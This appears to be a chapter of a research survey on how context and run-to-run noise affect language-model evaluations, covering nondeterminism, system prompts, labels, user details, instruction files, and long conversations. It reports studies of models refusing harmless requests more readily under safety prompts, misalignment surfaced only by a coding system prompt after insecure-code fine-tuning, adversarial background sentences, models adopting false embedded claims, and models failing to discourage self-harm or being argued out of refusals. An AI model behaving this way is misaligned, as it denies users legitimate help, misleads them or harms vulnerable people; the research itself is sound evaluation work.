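Outputs vary between runs mainly because the software deliberately draws each token at random. Before each draw, it in effect raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 the first token's probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. As T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. Evaluators often set the temperature to 0, hoping to get repeatable answers.

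Even without random sampling, repeated runs of the same prompt often give different outputs, because computers round numbers. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last digits.

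Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced the changing order of addition to the load on the server. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chips split up long sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times, although no text passes between users. The lab also showed that a chip repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gets identical results, which is evidence against the common explanation that the unpredictable timing of parallel processors causes the differences.

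Such small differences change the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely. The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This change slows generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

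LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this fix. The fix helps evaluators who run a model themselves, but those who call a commercial model usually cannot use it. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most providers either give users no control over the random seed or do not keep results repeatable when their infrastructure changes.

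Hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The size of the test also matters, since the same model varied by only 1.04 points on a set of 500 problems. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) names driver and software library updates as further causes.

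Agents can amplify these differences because the result of each step becomes part of the input to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model and the software around it, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Runs that started with the same context often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Once runs diverge, their contexts differ, so some of the noise in the final score is an effect of context.

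The spread can be much larger. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tool-use tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task had an independent 69% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. Grading contributed to the spread because a language model wrote new criteria for each run.

Providers can also change the system that a model's name refers to. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Li and Liu, 2026) records the model identifier, access route, date and settings of its runs because hosted models can change over time. Mizrahi and colleagues left commercial models out of their main tests partly because providers reportedly added undisclosed text around users' prompts or sent the prompts to other models.

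Temperature, rounding and new weights are all outside the context window. The variation they cause doesn't support either view, since both are about predicting behaviour from the model and some or all of the text in the window. But a hidden system prompt is inside the window, so if a provider edits it, any resulting change in behaviour is an effect of surrounding context. An evaluator who can't see the prompt may mistake that effect for noise.

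Running a test many times on the same day does not average out the effect of either kind of update. If an evaluator tests one context in March and another in April, an update between the two could look like an effect of context. Alternating between the contexts within one session largely avoids this.

### Estimating a noise floor

Take the model from the start of this section. Suppose the evaluator writes three paraphrases of the request and runs all four wordings 400 times each, with and without the line about the company. The numbers here are invented:

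| Wording | Refusals without the line | Refusals with the line | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 29% | +7 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 30% | 39% | +9 |
| Paraphrase 2 | 26% | 29% | +3 |
| Paraphrase 3 | 34% | 43% | +9 |
| **Average** | **28%** | **35%** | **+7** |

The first step is to estimate how much a rate varies when only the run changes. The standard error of a rate p over n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.2 points for a rate of 28% and 400 runs. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3 points. The 7-point rise for the original wording is more than twice that, so it is probably not a fluke.

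Rewording changes the rate more than rerunning does. The four rates without the line have a variance of 26.7 squared points. Reruns alone would produce about 5, which leaves about 22 for wording, or a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. A change in wording could therefore easily move the rate by 7 points with no change of context. With only the original wording, the evaluator could not tell whether the model had responded to the information about the company or just to a different string of text.

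Using all four wordings gives better evidence. The line raised the refusal rate for every wording, and the four changes have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Their average of 7 points has a standard error of 2.8/√4 = 1.4 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 11.5. The evaluator compares each wording with and without the line, so differences between the wordings' own refusal rates cancel. Rewording the added line as well would help show whether the effect depends on one phrasing of it. In the writing-task experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, the paraphrase and temperature comparisons served as a similar baseline for how much outputs vary when only the wording or the run changes.

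An evaluator who reruns a whole benchmark must not count the reruns as new questions. Running 30 problems ten times gives 300 answers to only 30 problems. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that at temperature 0, the extreme case, the reruns may be copies, and a test that treats them as independent gives unreliable results.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this matters. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For a fixed set of N problems with R runs of each, the standard error due to reruns is

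√(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (N × R))

where pᵢ is the model's chance of passing problem i. Suppose a model always passes 40 of 100 problems, always fails 40, and has an even chance on the other 20. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is then 0.05, and one run of each problem gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Treating all 100 as even chances would give 5. In the real data, pooling all the runs made confidence intervals about twice as wide as they should be for this fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate how much reruns vary. The estimate applies only to the temperature and benchmark in the pilot.

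Paraphrases require more judgement, because someone has to decide that the meaning has not changed. Haase and colleagues counted an instruction to use "no titles or colons" as a minor variation, but it reduced the share of unique ideas by 5.9 points. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) reworded a task's instructions to stress either agreement or contradiction between the same two sentences, and expected the answers to shift accordingly. An evaluator who includes rewordings like these will set the floor too high and may dismiss a real effect of context. Changing only a comma will set it too low.

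## Experiments that keep the request and change the instructions, labels or user details around it

To measure the effect of the surrounding context, experimenters keep the wording of the request fixed and change one thing around it, such as the system prompt, a label or a detail about the user. In terms of p(y | q, e), they hold q fixed and vary one part of e. If the answers shift by more than the noise floor, that part of e had an effect. Whether the effect is a fault depends on whether the change altered what a good answer would be.

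### System prompts and refusals

Suppose a company adds a line about safety to its system prompt, and the model then refuses more harmful requests. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply be refusing more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these possibilities. Refusing a harmful request counts as a hit, and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm. Then

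d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% gives z = 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 20% gives −0.84.

It helps to imagine that the model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests form one bell curve, and those of harmful requests form another of the same width, further up the scale. The discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two peaks. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, so a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. Here is a made-up case:

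| | Before the new line | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 80% (z = 0.84) | 93% (z = 1.48) |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 20% (z = −0.84) | 42% (z = −0.20) |
| Discriminability, d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.64 |

Only the model's threshold for refusing has moved, but an evaluator who tested only harmful requests might conclude that the model had become better at recognising harm, because the share it failed to refuse would fall from 20% to 7%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the share of correct decisions falls from 80% to 75.5%, because the model also refuses more harmless requests. If refusals of harmless requests had stayed at 20%, d′ would have risen to 2.32.

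In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this method to 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts, covering eight priorities (such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification) at three levels of detail, with three wordings of each. Ten open-weight models received the same 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe, under every prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost.

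The average criterion was 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.36, a typical value in this experiment, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81%, and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more readily, lowering the criterion from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for those with a fallback rule for uncertain cases. Discriminability (d′) did not differ significantly across these three types of prompt (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

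The priority in the prompt had some effect on d′, which was 2.46 under prompts to answer directly and 2.25 under prompts to answer only when the evidence supports it. But the choice of priority accounted for only 8% of the variance in d′ that the other factors left unexplained, while the choice of model accounted for 91%. For the criterion, the choice of priority accounted for 29%. A test under a single system prompt can therefore show a good deal about how well a model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, but not about its refusal rate. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not include an interaction between model and prompt in their analysis, so it does not show whether a new system prompt could reverse the ranking of two models.

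The measurements have weaknesses. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses from the frontier models. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, which matters because prompts to clarify raised the share of such questions from 32% to 47%. The main pattern still held when they restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests.

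These system prompts changed what the developer was asking for, so the models were right to respond to them. In a similar experiment on code review, the context should have made no difference. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) compares how often models flag the same code as vulnerable under different framings. Under a neutral framing, Llama 4 flagged 91% of the vulnerable C and C++ samples and 91% of the safe ones. Under a positive framing, it flagged 54% and 57%. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished vulnerable code from safe code, was close to zero under both framings, so the framing changed only how readily it flagged code.

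Models can also respond too little to instructions. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges, which label requests safe or unsafe under a written policy. One revised policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made even neutral information on sensitive topics unsafe. In a multilingual dataset, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when more than 15% should have changed. They responded more than twice as strongly when the same policies were presented as rules for sorting texts into classes 1 and 2, without mentioning safety. This suggests that the judges could apply the new rules but their training on what counts as safe interfered.

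A system prompt can also bring out behaviour that a test without one would miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose fine-tuning data deliberately included some insecure code. With no system prompt, the DeepSeek models appeared well behaved on general questions, whatever the share of insecure code. When given a system prompt about coding, they produced misaligned answers more often as that share grew. The questions were the same, so the coding prompt should not have affected how ethical the answers were.

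### Labels, markers and separate messages

Software that supplies documents to a model often puts a short label such as "Reference:" in front of each one. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the label affects how much the model relies on the text. They picked one wrong option for each of 500 multiple-choice questions and put a sentence before the question stating that this option was correct. They varied only the label on this sentence. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose that wrong option, and its accuracy without the false sentence.

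| Model | Accuracy without the false sentence | No label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

These differences are far too large to be noise. GPT-5.5 chose the wrong option under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:" on 421 questions, and did the reverse on none. Particular words alone don't explain the effect either, because when the researchers put the "Instruction:" sentence inside an "Example:" frame, GPT-5.5 adopted it only 5.8% of the time. On arithmetic word problems, where the model has to work out the answer, adoption was close to zero even when the context contained a misleading earlier solution.

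It is debatable how much of this is a fault. The correct option is the same under every label, but "Example:" suggests that the sentence may be about another question, and a model could reasonably read "Instruction:" as an order to give that answer. Those readings do not explain why Llama-3-8B followed the sentence 88.4% of the time under the made-up label "Zorple:". The result with no label is also worrying, since GPT-5.5 could usually answer correctly but still followed an unsupported claim. A test of how well models use documents therefore partly measures the effect of the labels its designers chose.

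The way a user delivers information may matter too. The same text could arrive in one message, in two messages or in a file, and the nearest experiments to a direct comparison each cover part of this. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, studied messages in which a user asks for an edit, pastes in some text and then types a casual remark such as "I barely slept last night". The model should leave the remark out of the edited text. The researchers gave 20 models 300 such jobs and varied only how the remark was separated from the pasted text. They ignored any content that a model also produced when the remark was absent. Rates for three of the models were:

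| What separates the remark from the pasted text | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new line | 19.0% | 32.0% | 29.3% |
| A blank line | 21.0% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Markers around the pasted text | 2.0% | 11.7% | 3.0% |
| Markers and an instruction to leave out text outside them | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The blank line did not significantly reduce the error in any of the 20 models, while markers did in 19. Most models included a remark in the output more often when it resembled the pasted text, such as a code comment after code, which is understandable because nothing in the input shows where the paste ended. The right output is the same in every row, so differences between rows measure how well each format prevents a mistake.

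*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares one message with two. It measures how far messages shift a model towards a particular answer to an arithmetic question, using a logarithmic scale on which the effects of independent pieces of evidence would add up. The measured effects did not add up, and a second message that agreed with the first had less effect than the first. Later messages counted for more than earlier ones, and models largely discounted an exact repeat. Discounting a repeat is sensible because it contains no new information, but the effect of order is harder to defend if the order is arbitrary.

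### Ordinary-looking background text

Added text that looks harmless can change a decision, but how often it does depends greatly on how the experimenter chooses the text. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four small or specialised systems that return a probability for each option in a fixed list. They kept only the decisions that a system initially got right and chose one wrong option for each as a target. Another model then wrote background sentences that fitted the input without changing the correct answer. In one example about climate ethics, an added sentence on consequences for later generations moved a system from 97% confidence in the right option to 54% in the wrong one.

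A single added sentence produced the chosen error in 2.2% to 8.4% of decisions when the writer did not know the target, and in 16.2% to 21.6% when the writer did. When the writer could also test up to 64 additions per decision and build on the most effective ones, the error occurred in 61.4% to 73.2% of decisions. Three human annotators reviewed 250 of the successful additions. For 91.6% of these, at least two annotators judged the addition natural and free of anything that should change the answer.

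The highest figures show that a harmful context exists for most of these decisions, which matters if someone may be looking for one. They are little help in estimating how often such a context would turn up by chance. The first range is more informative for ordinary use, although it excludes switches to wrong options other than the target, and the people who write real contexts are not trying to be neutral.

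Alloula and colleagues gave their safety judges irrelevant explanations of slang or events, taken from other requests, and found no notable drop in overall performance. Some individual verdicts did change, however, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall score. Relevant explanations improved the judges' scores on a dataset of recent slang and events by about 10%.

### Who is asking, and why

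Security work is a natural place to test the effect of a user's stated purpose, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) asked models to analyse, demonstrate and exploit software flaws. On 50 of the benchmark's tasks, the request followed one of four introductions, which presented the user as a student with a lab assignment, a member of a security team, a tester working for a client, or someone benchmarking models. The last of these is also a sign of testing, which raises separate issues.

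The introductions made little difference for three of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive when given a reason for the work. It refused 54.5% of the risky requests with no introduction and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. Claude Opus 5.5 became more cautious. It refused every risky request with or without an introduction, but the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. These percentages come from single runs of 77 risky and 73 safe requests, so the smallest shifts are only two or three requests and could easily be noise. The largest are 26 requests for GPT-5.6 Terra and 12 for Claude Opus 5.5.

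Whether a stated purpose should count is a policy question. A professional tester legitimately needs some risky help, but anyone can claim to be one. It is also unclear what produced the refusals. Across the benchmark's main runs, providers' content filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by closed models. Users see the same refusal either way, but an evaluator should not treat a change in a provider's filter as evidence about the model's own dispositions.

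Personal details can change a model's answer even when they have no bearing on the request. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to name the best music album ever, 50 times per condition. At their lowest temperature setting, the model named Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of runs and the Beatles' *Abbey Road* in the rest. When the user was American, it named *Abbey Road* in 64% of runs. When the user was Nigerian, it sometimes named an album by the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti, but still named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 80% of runs. The model also named *Abbey Road* more often for older users, and somewhere between the ages of 60 and 70 that became its most common answer.

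Other details had little or no clear effect. *The Dark Side of the Moon* got 92% for a male user and 80% for a Spanish one, and with 50 runs per condition neither figure is clearly different from 90%. The American result is well outside the variation expected from rerunning, but Garcia-Lorite and Merino did not try several wordings of each detail, so part of the shift may come from the phrasing. Nationality should not matter to which album is the best ever, but using it may be appropriate if the question is taken as a request for a recommendation. Harry and colleagues also got a null result with different descriptions of the user, which is further evidence that such details often make little difference.

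Dialect is harder to isolate because changing it also changes the wording. In a 2024 study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared texts in African American English with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning. They reported that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Dialect is irrelevant to guilt, so the difference in convictions was a fault. The dialect belonged to the person the models were judging, so the experiment did not test whether users who write in African American English get worse help.

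### Places, industries and the security of code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The model completed each of 50 coding tasks five times under each of 121 system prompts. The prompts differed only in whom the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation based in Taiwan. Without such details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

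The location is irrelevant to writing secure code, so any real effect would be a fault. But each system prompt produced only 250 answers. If the baseline also has 250 answers and all answers are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and a few differences this large would appear by chance among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike states that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, but it does not publish the separate rates or test results needed to check this. The language model that graded the code was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers.

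CrowdStrike's finding on refusals is much clearer. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the original weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have caused the refusals. The result may depend on which version an evaluator tests. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 diverged from other models on questions sensitive in China, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version diverged on politically sensitive questions about the United States.

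Newer work found no general effect of industry on code security. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) gave seven models nine coding tasks in a neutral form and in versions for eight industries, including healthcare, defence and nuclear power. One model returned no code. For the other six, automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs in the neutral form and 13.2% when only the terminology changed, a difference well within chance (p = 0.76). Fuller industry descriptions gave 11.4% (p = 0.24), and similar descriptions for online shops and education gave 10.5%, so the small drop was not specific to critical infrastructure. The terminology-only comparison is the cleanest because the fuller versions also left out details of the function to be written.

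Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's null result makes a broad effect of industry unlikely, but it cannot confirm or refute CrowdStrike's more specific claim. The scanners flagged nothing in six of the nine tasks under any condition, yet two reviewers who checked 90 programs from those tasks found that 24 were vulnerable. In a seventh task, the scanners flagged every neutral program, so the rate could only fall. The comparisons for single industries could reliably detect only differences of about nine points, slightly more than the 8.2 points in CrowdStrike's Tibet example. The experiment also used no political triggers, and DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43% of requests.

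Models readily pick up patterns from examples, so insecure code in the context is a more direct influence to test. *SoK* (2025) nevertheless reports another null result, in which models shown a single insecure example, with identical instructions, did not reproduce its vulnerability.

### Instruction files in code repositories

Many software projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how the project is organised and which tools to use. The agent's software loads it into the context window before the request. These files are meant to change behaviour, so the concern here is that they might have no effect. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written such files. The agents worked with no file, a file generated by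 a language model or, in the smaller projects, the developers' own file.

None of the files significantly changed the share of tasks that the agents solved. Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points in the well-known projects (p = 0.87) and by 2 points in the smaller ones (p = 0.37), while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). Each agent attempted each task only once, so a real effect of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. Developers' files did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038).

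The files had a much clearer effect on how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, and generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%. An evaluator who recorded only whether the agents solved each task would have missed these effects. Agents took at least as many steps to reach the relevant code with a file as without one. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more, partly because it kept searching for and rereading the instruction file, whose text was already in its context window.

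## Experiments on long conversations, stored memory and unrelated text

The experiments described so far mostly added short pieces of text to the context. After an afternoon's chat, however, the context window may hold dozens of messages and replies, along with documents, search results and a summary of earlier chats. Most evaluations test models in a nearly empty window, so they would miss any effect of this material.

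Accumulated text could change a model's behaviour in at least three ways. The model may find it harder to locate and use relevant facts. It may continue a pattern from earlier turns, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. And something it has read or discussed may change the views it expresses.

### Separating length from content

Long conversations differ from short ones in more than length. By message 300, a user has usually revealed more about themselves, and people who chat that long may differ from other users. If the model is more agreeable at message 300 than at message 3, the cause could be the amount of text, what the user has revealed, the model's earlier replies, or the kind of conversation that lasts that long.

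Experimenters can separate some of these causes by asking the same question after different histories of equal length. Suppose a model endorses a user's bad plan 30% of the time in an empty window, and 45% of the time after 100 messages of that user's own chat. The rates here are invented:

| History before the question | Endorses the plan | What the gap to the last row measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Everything about the history |
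| Unrelated filler | 35% | The content of the history |
| Another user's chat | 37% | This user's details and topics |
| The user's own exchanges, shuffled | 40% | The order of the conversation |
| The user's own exchanges, in order | 45% | |

An evaluator who compared only the first and last rows would attribute all 15 points to what the user said, although unrelated text accounts for 5 of them. The filler's content may also affect the result, and the UK AI Security Institute deliberately varies it in a simulated workplace.

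### Finding relevant facts among other text

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the retrieval-software company Chroma, tested whether a longer input alone makes a fact harder for a model to use. The researchers hid a sentence, such as a classmate's writing tip, in essays or scientific papers of eight different lengths, and asked 18 models about it. With the question and hidden sentence unchanged, accuracy fell as the surrounding text grew. It fell faster when the question was less similar to the sentence. Adding a similar sentence that didn't answer the question, such as a tip from a professor instead of a classmate, lowered accuracy further.

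All 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order. Hong and colleagues had expected the hidden sentence to stand out more in coherent essays, and they have no explanation for the opposite result. Surrounding texts can therefore have different effects even when they are the same length and contain the same sentences.

They also used 306 questions about a user's chat history. The models saw either the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, or the whole history, about 113,000 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was largest for Claude models, mainly because they often replied that the history did not contain the answer. An accuracy score counts that reply as just as wrong as a confidently made-up answer, but it is less harmful to a user.

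Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tested much shorter texts. They kept a passage of up to 256 tokens containing the answer and added unrelated passages in front of it, up to a total of 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that require facts from several documents, and from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions about a single passage. With 200 questions of each kind, the first drop is much too large to be chance, but the second could be partly chance. Length may not explain all of the first drop, because they kept only one passage per question and some of the necessary facts may have been missing at every length. A model can sometimes guess the answer from a single passage, and adding passages makes guessing harder because they contain other possible answers.

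Newer models also have trouble with outdated information that accumulates in the context window. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026), an agent read a file containing a false fact. The researchers corrected the file immediately afterwards, but the false version stayed in the context window.

| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
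| File correct from the start | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| File corrected after the agent read it | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The same, with an alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |

An agent cannot know about a silent correction, so the result in the middle row is unsurprising. The result in the last row is more worrying because the agent could have reread the file after the alert.

### Requests spread over several messages

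People often explain what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects performance by splitting 600 standard test instructions into pieces. One maths problem became a question about how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages about how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. Fifteen models received each task ten times in each of three forms: the original instruction, a single message listing all the pieces, and a conversation in which a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

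With the list, models kept 95.1% of their original score on average, so the rewording itself lowered scores only slightly. In the conversations, their scores were 39% lower than with the original instruction, even though they had several attempts at many tasks. A conversation ended only when the model answered correctly or the user had no more information to reveal.

The loss came mainly from bad runs. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's 90th-percentile score across runs with its 10th-percentile score. In conversation, the 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the two more than doubled. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o's gap to 2.8 points with the original instruction, but left it at about 30 points in conversation.

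A further test helps to identify the cause. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user restated every piece in one message. GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks were:

| How GPT-4o received the request | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all pieces again | 76.6 |

The final message in the last row contained everything in the list that scored 90.9, so the difference of about 14 points comes from the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. Length is unlikely to be the main cause, since splitting a request into just two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable.

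*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) repeated the design with 750 factual questions and ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.6-27B. Scores were 17% lower in conversation when the models answered from memory, and 11.7% lower when software retrieved documents using all the user's messages so far. These drops are smaller than 39%, but the tasks were different, so the comparison does not show that newer models are less affected by conversation.

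Two retrieval methods also switched places in the conversations. With complete questions, dense retrieval, a standard method, scored 45.4 and ToG-2, a graph-based method, scored 44.4. In conversation, dense retrieval scored 39.4 and ToG-2 scored 40.7, though gaps this small may be noise.

Researchers disagree about why models do worse in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users intend and what models understand, rather than a lack of ability. Training can remove much of the problem in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to behave in a conversation as they would if they had received the full request at once, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. The size of the loss therefore depends on the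 model, and evaluators should measure it for each new one.

### Views after reading and debate

AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), written by one of the researchers behind the work, reports that Grok-4 changed its political answers after reading 80,000 words of conservative philosophy in its context window. The article's opening misleadingly says that the model was "trained" on this text, though the article later states that the effect requires no parameter updates. The underlying paper, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), defines the shift as the difference between a model's answers with and without the added text, with the same weights.

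Geng and colleagues asked six models 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control, before and after the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing. Half of the 14 reading topics leaned conservative and half progressive. The share of answers that changed ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok-4. When the models researched the same topics on the web, which mostly left short excerpts and summaries in the context window, between 1.7% and 10.8% of answers changed.

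These percentages include answers that might have changed on a rerun, so the net direction of change is better evidence. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading, but most of these changes cancelled out. Its overall position moved only 7.2 points to the right after conservative texts and 1.4 points to the left after progressive ones. Length alone does not easily explain these shifts, since it would not push answers in opposite directions.

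To find out which content mattered, the researchers blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question. In a small test on selected texts and questions, Grok-4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts with 200 sentences removed. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information about the issue. That is plausible, but a long book still contains a great deal of political argument without those 200 sentences. As in the writing-task experiment, the model may have changed only its guess about what the user expected.

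Debate had larger effects. After ten rounds of discussion with another model about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. The two models had initially disagreed on all the safety questions, so their answers to these may have been unusually easy to shift. Changing position after a good argument about a moral dilemma can be reasonable, but coming to accept a request that the model had rightly refused is more troubling.

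### Real conversations with delusional users

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots. They selected excerpts of up to 20 messages. At each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. The history always came from the original transcript and never included the model's new replies. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm. This judging method was 77.9% accurate against human labels.

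For one model, GPT-5.4, Moore and colleagues also added up to 400 of the messages immediately before the excerpt, keeping only cases in which the full number was available. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with no added messages and 41.1% with 350.

One possible reason is that a longer history contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. To separate this from the depth of the conversation, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

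y = α + β₁ × (N / 100) + β₂ × (p / 0.1) + error

Here y is 1 if the new reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of earlier assistant replies that show the same behaviour. β₁ estimates the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same, and β₂ estimates the effect of a 10-point increase in p when N stays the same. GPT-5.4 received the earlier replies as its own side of the conversation, but GPT-4o wrote most of them, so p does not measure GPT-5.4's own past behaviour.

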